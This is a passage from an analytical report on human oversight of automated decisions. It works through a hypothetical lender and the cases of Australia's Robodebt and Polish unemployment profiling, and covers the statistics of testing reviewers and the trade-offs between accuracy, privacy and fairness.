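The Joint Research Centre recommends monitoring the combined results of AI and people, and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). The lender can't rely on asking its reviewers how much the system influences them, because participants in the experiment who said they had relied on the AI were not significantly more likely to follow it.

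As with the seeded test files, a month's figures would be weak evidence about any one reviewer. If ten reviewers shared the 1,600 approvals equally, each would reverse only one or two in group A and about five in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People can choose unfairly even when an AI's recommendations are fair. Kaya and Bogers cite earlier research in which an AI system gave people lists of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where the people choosing had strong preferences.

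### Explanations of unfair outputs

An explanation can help an overseer recognise unfairness if the system uses a forbidden characteristic openly. But the explanations in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make participants resist the generic system. Every participant who had AI support saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

Explanations are less helpful when a system discriminates through facts other than gender itself. Removing gender from the data, as the Joint Research Centre did for its fair system, is known as fairness through unawareness. A lender's system that never receives an applicant's gender might still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. An attribution would list "gap in employment" as a factor, which a reviewer might take for an ordinary financial concern. The reviewer would need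 figures for many men and women to find out whether this factor put women at a disadvantage.

Teodorescu and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", where an explanation tool makes a biased model look unbiased. Explanations can also lead people to override a model more often without making the overrides more accurate, as in the experiment on guesses about people's occupations. When an explanation highlights a word related to gender, the word may be a sign of bias, or it may be relevant to the person's job.

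### Checking for bias requires sensitive data

To compare how it treats different groups, the lender has to know which applicants belong to each. But collecting data on their ethnicity or health intrudes on their privacy and creates records that someone could misuse. Reviewers who can see those records may also discriminate more.

Jobindex faced this conflict over gender. In September 2021 it stopped asking new users for their gender because it did not want recruiters to consider it. To measure gender bias, Kaya and Bogers then had to infer the missing genders from first names. They used about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender, and gave each new person the gender that people with the same name had usually stated. In tests, the method gave an answer for 94.5% of people and was almost always right.

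This protected women from one source of bias, but it also meant researchers assigned a gender to people whom Jobindex had deliberately not asked about it. First names are a good guide to gender in Denmark, but a weaker guide to ethnicity and almost no guide to disability, so the lender could not rely on the same method for every group.

Errors in the inferred labels can hide unfairness. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with approval rates of 50% and 42%, and the lender mislabels 10% of each group as the other. The measured rates would be 49.2% and 42.8%, a gap of 6.4 points instead of 8. If the lender mislabelled 25% of each group, the measured gap would be 4 points.

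The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing some of the necessary data, such as data about ethnic origin or health, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are also personal data, but this prohibition does not cover them.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data in exceptional cases, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data, avoid sharing the data with other organisations, and delete the data once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

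This permission applied only to providers, so a lender that had bought its system could not rely on the permission to check its own decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The lender would need to check the amended Act for the conditions that now apply.

If the law allows, the lender could ask applicants for their ethnicity on a separate, voluntary form and store the answers away from the loan files, so that neither the reviewers nor the AI system would see them. A program could match the answers to the decisions and give the analyst only the totals for each group. The analyst could then check for discrimination without needing to know any individual's ethnicity.

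People who fear discrimination may be the least willing to fill in voluntary forms. If they are also the people the lender treats worst, its figures will understate the problem. The analyst could supplement these figures with counterfactual tests on invented applications. These tests need no sensitive data about real people, but they can detect only the forms of discrimination that the analyst thinks to test.

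## Accountability and the proof that oversight works

If the lender's analyst finds that reviewers have wrongly refused people in one group, somebody has to explain the refusals, correct them and accept the consequences. Human oversight can help because the lender can name who decided each application. But it can also weaken accountability if the lender blames a reviewer for a fault that its managers or the system's provider caused.

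### Responsibility and blame

When a person has to approve each decision to refuse an application, the applicant has someone to complain to. Unlike software, that person can lose their job or give evidence in court, and a reviewer who expects questions has a reason to check the file.

It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for a wrong decision only if they could have recognised and changed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The EDPS quotes her point that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, as the pilots had to in an Air France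 crash.

The 2018 Uber crash is a partial example, because the operator was distracted but Uber had also removed other safeguards. An inquiry into her conduct alone would have missed Uber's part.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a similar criticism of government policy. He argues that people can't do what oversight policies require of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. Agencies then adopt these algorithms with a false sense of security, and both they and the vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

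One reply is that Elish and Green describe badly designed oversight, and that organisations should design it better. *How Context Matters*, a study of Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, lends this some support. It identifies four kinds of factor that shaped how staff oversaw the system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Governments and employers can change many of these factors.

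The reply is a better defence of oversight than of the policies Green criticises. If a rule requires a reviewer but no evidence that the reviewer helps, an agency can comply by using badly designed oversight, which is usually cheaper. Green's proposal allows oversight that works, so the disagreement is over whether agencies must prove that it works before they use a system.

Evidence gathered before launch can also go out of date as workloads and staff change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuous assessment of human control, and warns that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

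### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover alleged overpayments to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The department divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the department automatically raised a debt.

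Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The department would spread their yearly income of A$26,000 evenly and estimate A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero, according to APO's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a summary of the official inquiry.

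Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

The EDPS presents the Robodebt scheme, which it dates from 2016, as a failure of human review. In its account, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices and could, at least in theory, have overridden them, but they skipped proper checks to meet their targets.

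Other accounts differ. Mortgage Business dates the start to July 2015, and Information Age describes automatic debts. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which suggests the problem was a lack of human review more than careless review. Each account could be true of a different stage, since staff did handle inquiries and requests to review debts.

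People who questioned a debt had trouble getting a proper review. For some periods the department's letters gave no contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department hired short-term staff who lacked the expertise to handle people's questions. The inquiry also received evidence that the welfare agency, Centrelink, refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. Someone who no longer had payslips from five years earlier could therefore be unable to disprove a debt, even though the department had never properly established that it was owed.

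More careful staff could have caught some of the false debts by asking employers for records, but repeating the calculation would only have given the same wrong answer. Staff also could not make the method lawful, a problem that began higher up. In January and February 2015 another department, Social Services, raised concerns about the need to change the law, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. The inquiry found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading.

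Robodebt therefore supports Elish's warning. If a named employee had approved every notice, the government could have blamed hundreds of employees for a method that ministers and senior officials had chosen. Robodebt is weaker evidence for Green's claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems, because the government does not seem to have relied much on human review to defend the scheme.

The inquiry recommended giving people a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how automated decisions work. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An expert who saw the averaging rule could have identified the fault without seeing any recipient's file.

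### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and staff had the formal power to override it. The software added up points from 24 questions, eight of which it answered from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person to answer the other 16, then accepted or changed the profile the software proposed. About a third of unemployed people received the third profile, which excluded them from most support.

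The counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, about one in 170, according to ministry data cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. One job centre with staff shortages processed 60 to 70 people a day. At the national rate, its counsellors together would have changed about one profile every two or three days. Later research found a higher share, but still below 4%.

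Working conditions help explain why changes were so rare. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. Counsellors who changed a profile had to write a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the main reason was lack of time, but that staff also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

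These rules made counsellors accountable only when they disagreed with the software, so a counsellor who accepted a wrong profile did not have to explain why. The lender avoids this imbalance if its reviewers write their notes whether or not they agree with the system.

The EDPS concludes that the Polish counsellors were "functionally unable" to monitor the system and intervene meaningfully. That is a little too strong, since 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. They could also influence the result without an override. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so counsellors had to choose another answer, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score.

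*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds as invisible discretion. An auditor who counted only overrides would have underestimated how much the counsellors influenced the results. The workarounds also made accountability worse, because an override at least left a written reason, whereas an adjusted answer looked like something the unemployed person had said. That person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal.

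A low override rate does not show how many profiles were wrong. According to a document from the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, the law required job centres to choose a profile suited to the person's needs. But the ministry adjusted the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 it changed these targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. The ministry could therefore change many more people's profiles by adjusting the formula than counsellors did through overrides.

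Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it because the government, not parliament, had decided what personal data the system could use. The government abolished profiling by December 2019. As in Australia, institutions outside the job centres stopped the system, which fits Green's preference for institutional oversight. But they took about five years, whereas Green's proposal would have required public approval before the system started.

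### Checklists and practical tests

A checklist would not necessarily have revealed these problems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor might check under Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been adequately trained and made aware of automation bias. The Polish system would have passed a similar check on whether the overseer had the power to change a result.

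Checklists take little effort, and they can find real faults. If the lender's reviewers cannot reverse a decision, it doesn't take an experiment to show that their oversight doesn't work. But ticking every item shows only that the lender has put certain measures in place.

The alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. An organisation can also compare different designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Langer and colleagues point out that such testing takes time and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the tests, for instance whether a software update or a change of staff calls for a new one.

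They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a practical test when a checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but a clear result can still be wrong. It would be safer to use the checklist to rule out obviously inadequate oversight, then test any high-risk system that passes.

### How much 100 seeded errors can show

The lender can start with the seeded test files that it mixes into its reviewers' work. If reviewers catch a share *d* of *n* such files, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

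margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

The table applies this to a catch rate of 40%.

| Seeded files | Margin of error | Likely range for a 40% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 points | 21% to 59% |
| 100 | 10 points | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 5 points | 35% to 45% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 37% to 43% |

The lender needs four times as many files to halve the margin. A hundred files a month would be enough to reveal that reviewers were missing almost everything, but not to track small changes. If the team caught 40 one month and 30 the next, the difference could easily be chance.

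The lender also needs to know how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. If 5% of the system's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those, review helps only if they reverse fewer than 1.6% of the correct ones. If they catch 50%, the limit is 2.6%. The lender's reviewers reverse 3% of correct decisions, so they add more errors than they remove at any catch rate from 30% to 50%. If they reversed 2%, a test with 100 seeded files would be too small to show whether review helped.

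Seeded files also test only the errors someone thought to invent. A payslip that contradicts the form is easy to create and fairly easy to spot. It is much harder to create a file in which the system has misjudged whether somebody will repay, because nobody knows what the right forecast was. So the team might catch 40% of the seeded errors but almost none of the bad forecasts.

### Comparing decisions with and without review

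A more direct test would be to review a random half of the month's applications and let the system decide the rest. At the lender's usual rates, about 250 of the 5,000 unreviewed applications would be decided wrongly, compared with about 293 of the 5,000 reviewed ones. That gap of 0.85 percentage points is slightly smaller than the margin of error of about 0.9 points, so one month would not quite be enough to show that review was doing harm, but two months probably would be.

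This test would leave 5,000 people a month with a decision that no person had checked, which EU law allows only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The lender can avoid this problem by recording both the system's proposed decision and the reviewer's final one for every application. The two differ only in the 485 cases where the reviewer reversed the system, so the lender needs to examine only those cases to compare the results with and without review. If fewer than half of the reversals were corrections, review increased the number of errors.

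In the example, 200 of the 485 reversals (41%) were corrections. A random sample of 200 reversals would estimate this share to within about 7 percentage points, enough to show that it was below half.

The lender still has to find out which reversals were right. It can eventually tell from repayments if a reviewer changed a refusal to an approval, but an applicant whose approval was reversed has no loan to repay. Independent staff could reassess the new refusals without seeing either earlier decision, although they could still misjudge who would have repaid.

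Looking only at reversals also misses how review affects the rest of the organisation. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect staff to catch its mistakes. If the lender did this, the system's own error rate might be higher than it would have been without reviewers, and the comparison would not show it.

### From errors to harm

Article 14 aims to reduce risks to people, and the number of wrong decisions is only a rough measure of harm. Suppose a wrong approval costs a borrower €3,000 in debt they can't repay, and a wrong refusal costs an applicant €500 because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price.

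| What reviewers do | Harm prevented by 200 corrections | Harm caused by 285 wrongful reversals | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn approvals into refusals | €600,000 | €142,500 | €457,500 less harm |
| Turn refusals into approvals | €100,000 | €855,000 | €755,000 more harm |

In both rows, review adds 85 wrong decisions a month, but it prevents harm in one row and causes much more harm in the other. Real reviewers would make both kinds of reversal, and the harm from a wrong decision would vary from person to person. The lender could estimate this harm from missed payments, upheld complaints and interviews with refused applicants.

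Robodebt shows why such measures matter. Targets for the number of debt notices would have made the scheme look productive, even though people took out loans or used up their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe.

### European and international standards

Technical standards could specify which of these tests companies should run. Langer and colleagues name two documents that would cover human oversight, both still in development in 2025.

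- The Trustworthiness Framework comes from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies.
- ISO/IEC CD 42105 comes from ISO and the IEC, their international counterparts. "CD" stands for committee draft, a stage at which the text can still change.

The European document could matter more to the lender's provider. Under the AI Act, once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An international standard has this effect only if the European standards bodies adopt it and it goes through the same process. If the European standard required only training and a stop button, a provider could gain this presumption without showing that anyone could oversee its system well.

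Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies can't be sure they comply, which may discourage small businesses from using AI. Almost any arrangement could also count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best available.

A standard could require companies to report how many cases they tested, how many errors their overseers caught and how many correct decisions the overseers reversed. Requiring the same catch rate in every industry would make little sense, because a missed cancer and a mistaken loan refusal do different amounts of harm. The lender should also name a manager who receives the test results and has the authority to change the reviewers' workload or withdraw the system, because the reviewers can do neither.

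## Choosing when the requirements conflict

Suppose the lender's tests show that reviewers catch more errors when they can read an applicant's bank statements. The manager responsible for the system then has to choose between fewer wrong decisions and more privacy, and measuring either one more precisely won't settle the question.

### Conflicts that better design removes

A better design can remove some conflicts. For example, when the lender's reviewers checked only the 1,000 least certain applications instead of all 10,000, they read fewer files and left fewer wrong decisions.

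Other solutions resolve one conflict but create another. In a 2019 blog post for the UK's data protection regulator, Binns and Gallo describe AI systems that discriminate against a minority because they have too little data about it. Collecting more data can make such a system both fairer and more accurate, but it reduces that minority's privacy.

They also describe a lender that stops its credit model from using postcodes, which can stand in for race. Postcodes may also indicate job security, so removing them may make the model less accurate. The lender might recover some accuracy by asking applicants directly about their job security, which would again mean collecting more data.

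A conflict is a real trade-off if no possible design improves one quality without making another worse. This is hard to establish because there may be a better design that nobody has thought of yet. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a revised version of the paper about the fictional bank, Cresswell (2025) asks theorists to prove which qualities are irreconcilable. Such proofs already exist for several common definitions of fairness, which no system can satisfy all at once.

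### Lists of known conflicts

Designers can also start from conflicts others have found. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) list ten interactions among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Not all are harmful, and some depend on the circumstances. For example, training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it more accurate when training data is scarce, but is likely to make it less accurate when there is plenty. Where transparency conflicts with privacy or robustness, Sanderson et al. suggest disclosing more to trusted parties, such as an auditor, than to the public.

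Cresswell examines every pair of five qualities: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (estimating how sure a model is). In all ten pairs, a method for improving one quality can harm the other, and for nine pairs the paper gives examples of harm in both directions. Cresswell searched for harmful interactions, so the review is good evidence that conflicts are widespread but does not show how severe they would be in a particular system. To find out, developers should test every quality after each change.

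Neither list includes human oversight. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu leave out accountability, partly because it is hard to quantify, and oversight comes under accountability in the Australian government principles they use as an example. Cresswell suggests that people could act as "a backstop when aspects are in tension". But these people may read personal data, reverse correct decisions or treat groups differently, so a designer should add oversight to the list of qualities that can conflict.

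### Three designs for the lender

Suppose the lender is considering three designs. Under *full review*, staff check every application using the complete file. Under *selective review*, they check only the 1,000 least certain applications, using redacted files. Under *automation with appeal*, the system decides everything, an analyst monitors the results each month, and refused applicants can ask a person to reconsider.

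The comparison uses some more invented numbers. Redaction lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch from 40% to 30%, and reviewers still reverse 3% of correct decisions. The system refuses 2,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. Of the 100 who appeal, 40 deserved a loan. Staff approve 30 of those 40 and wrongly approve 3 of the other 60. The table leaves out the cost of monthly monitoring because the lender needs it under every design.

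| | Full review | Selective review | Automation with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, ordinary month | 585 | 448 | 473 |
| Wrong decisions, recession that the confidence scores miss | 1,155 | 1,448 | 1,473 |
| Privacy: files that staff read | 10,000 complete | 1,000 redacted | 100 complete, at the applicant's request |
| Fairness | Reviewers can correct or add bias in any case | Redaction hides some signs of group membership, but people with unusual records get the most scrutiny | Reviewers have little chance to add bias, but appeals help only people who complain |
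| Explanation | A reviewer can give reasons for every decision | A reviewer can give reasons for 1,000 decisions | A person gives reasons only after an appeal |
| Staff time per month | 1,667 hours | 167 hours | 50 hours |

Selective review leaves 9,000 decisions to the system. In the EU, selective review would therefore need an exception to the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, as would automation with appeal.

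### Fixed minimums

The lender could set a minimum standard for every requirement and reject any design that fails one. This would prevent the lender from trading away an applicant's rights in order to save money.

Suppose the lender requires that a person take a real part in every refusal and that no more than 500 decisions a month be wrong. None of the three designs meets both requirements, because full review produces too many errors and the other two don't give a person a real part in every refusal.

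It could look for a fourth design. If staff reviewed only the 2,000 proposed refusals, with complete files, they would correct 80 of the 200 wrong ones and wrongly approve 54 other applicants. This would leave 474 wrong decisions and meet both standards. But if a wrong approval costs a borrower €3,000 and a wrong refusal costs an applicant €500, as in the earlier example, the reviewers would prevent €40,000 of harm and cause €162,000. A limit on the number of errors does not account for how much harm each one does.

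Minimums also give the lender no reason to do better than the standard, and somebody still has to choose them. With a limit of 450 errors instead of 500, selective review would pass and automation with appeal would fail. Whoever sets the limit therefore judges how many errors are worth tolerating to save staff time.

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruder approach, in which an organisation picks the most important quality and lets it override the others. This takes little effort but does not allow the qualities to be balanced against each other, and the paper associates it with "ethics washing", where an organisation does the least it can about ethical problems.

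### Discarding designs that another design beats

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto frontier. A manager can discard the rest without deciding how much privacy is worth compared with accuracy.

If the lender counts only files read, staff time and errors in an ordinary month, selective review dominates full review. It does not dominate automation with appeal, which leaves more errors but exposes fewer files and takes less time, so the manager would still have to choose between selective review and automation with appeal.

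Full review also becomes an option again if the lender compares designs on explanations or on errors in a recession, because it is the best design on both. Adding more criteria generally makes it harder to rule out any design.

This method may not narrow the choice, as an example from Sanderson and colleagues shows. A bank wants to identify customers by voice, or by voice and face, using either a simpler model or a neural network. The neural network adds 5% to accuracy but is harder to explain, and face data adds 10% but is worse for privacy. If the two gains are additive, none of the four combinations dominates another.

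A very bad design can also survive this method by being the best on one requirement. A lender that approved everybody without collecting any financial information would have excellent privacy and no staff costs, and would make the right decision for most applicants. But it would not protect borrowers from loans they could not repay, which is a reason to combine this method with minimum standards.

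Cresswell proposes using optimisation software to search for designs on the frontier, but leaves this for future work. The software would need a numerical measure of every quality, and errors are easier to measure than the value of an explanation.

### Weighing expected harm

A manager can choose between the remaining designs by weighing their effects. In the method that Sanderson and colleagues call quantitative ranking, each option gets a score for each relevant characteristic. The organisation multiplies the scores by weights that reflect the importance of each characteristic, then adds the results. The lender could do something similar in euros:

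monthly harm = (wrong decisions × harm of each) + (files read × privacy harm of each) + (staff hours × hourly cost)

Suppose a wrong decision does €1,000 of harm on average, reading a complete file does €5 of harm, reading a redacted one does €2, and an hour of staff time costs €40.

| | Wrong decisions | Privacy | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | €585,000 | €50,000 | €66,667 | €701,667 |
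| Selective review | €448,000 | €2,000 | €6,667 | €456,667 |
| Automation with appeal | €473,000 | €500 | €2,000 | €475,500 |

Selective review does about €19,000 less harm than the next best option. The privacy figures are guesses, but both would have to be more than 13 times higher before automation with appeal did better. A manager who tests the weights this way can find out which disagreements affect the choice.

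The lender has an incentive to choose weights that favor itself, because applicants bear most of the harm from errors and lost privacy. If it considered only its own interests, it might ignore privacy and treat a wrong refusal as a small loss of profit. A regulator could require it to consult applicants and to publish the result under each of several sets of weights. This would expose the lender's judgments to criticism, but some values are hard to express as numbers. Sanderson and colleagues give equality as an example.

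A more basic objection is that some rights should not go into the sum. Lower costs for everyone else do not make it acceptable for the lender to discriminate against an applicant because of their nationality. A utilitarian would add up the effects on everyone, whereas someone who follows the maximin principle would choose the design that is best for the worst-off person. Two developers with the same figures could therefore make different choices.

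EU law takes a middle position. The Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on many rights, including privacy, if the limits are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate, but it permits no exceptions to others, such as the right not to be tortured.

Sanderson and colleagues also draw on principlism, an approach to medical ethics that sets six conditions for putting one principle ahead of another:

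1. There is a stronger justification for the principle that takes priority.
2. Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as possible.
5. Its negative effects are as small as possible.
6. The people affected receive impartial treatment.

In ordinary months, reading every file increases errors instead of reducing them, so the lender fails the second condition. Selective review meets that condition, but the sixth is harder to meet because people with unusual incomes lose more privacy than others. The lender can use the conditions to identify this problem, but not to decide how much unequal scrutiny is acceptable. Sanderson and colleagues add that AI developers lack medicine's shared goals, long professional history and professional accountability, so the conditions may constrain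 them less than they constrain doctors.

The three rules work better together. The lender can set minimums for rights it may not trade away, discard dominated designs, and weigh the effects of the rest. Sanderson and colleagues recommend documenting the reasons for each trade-off. An auditor could then also check whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

### Assumptions that would change the choice

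The choice between selective review and automation with appeal depends heavily on how much redaction hinders reviewers. If redaction lowered their catch rate to 20% instead of 30%, both designs would leave about 473 wrong decisions. Automation with appeal would then be the better choice on these figures, because it exposes fewer files and takes less staff time. The lender could measure this effect by giving reviewers complete and redacted versions of its seeded files. About 400 files of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a 30% catch rate from a 20% one.

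A recession could make full review the better choice, because it would then leave about 290 fewer wrong decisions than selective review. Counting only errors, full review would be better overall if about one month in three were this bad. Appeals would correct few of the extra errors, because most would be loans to people who could not repay them, and few people appeal against being given a loan.

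For the same reason, a higher estimate of the harm from wrong approvals would weaken the case for relying on appeals. It would not necessarily favour selective review, since reviewers can also approve bad loans.

### A dashboard for several qualities

After choosing a design, the lender needs to keep monitoring properties such as fairness, explainability and resistance to attack. Ottun built a prototype called SPATIAL that measures these properties with separate programs, which he calls AI sensors, and displays the results on a dashboard. Users can compare two versions of a model side by side, and a language model adapts the explanations to their expertise. The fictional bank in Cresswell's paper could have used SPATIAL to catch its mistake.

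The dashboard keeps its measures separate instead of combining them into one trust score. Ottun criticises earlier scores for treating different properties as alike, and regards a coherent score as an unsolved problem. With separate measures, people can choose how to weight each one, but they must also decide what to do when one improves and another gets worse.

In one test, Ottun put false labels in the training data of five models that detect falls among elderly people. The models' average performance fell from 90% to 75% as the share of false labels rose to half. A measure based on SHAP explanations rose with that share, so it could warn an overseer that something was wrong. In another test, manipulated inputs reduced a network-monitoring model's accuracy from 96% to 71%. The SHAP values changed, but this was not enough to identify the cause.

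Ottun also tested the system with up to 100 simulated users. Numerical fairness measures took about 1.6 seconds on average and charts about 17 seconds. The privacy component timed out under heavy use when it recalculated the required noise for every request. Ottun fixed this by storing the value. Some explanation methods used so much computing power that they needed a dedicated machine, which made oversight more expensive.

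These tests showed that software can calculate and deliver the measures, but not that seeing them helps overseers make better decisions. Ottun also acknowledges that the thesis does not explore trade-offs between the properties and human involvement.

SPATIAL analyses a model and its data but not the work of reviewers, so the lender would also have to measure its final decisions, which files its staff opened and how much time they spent.
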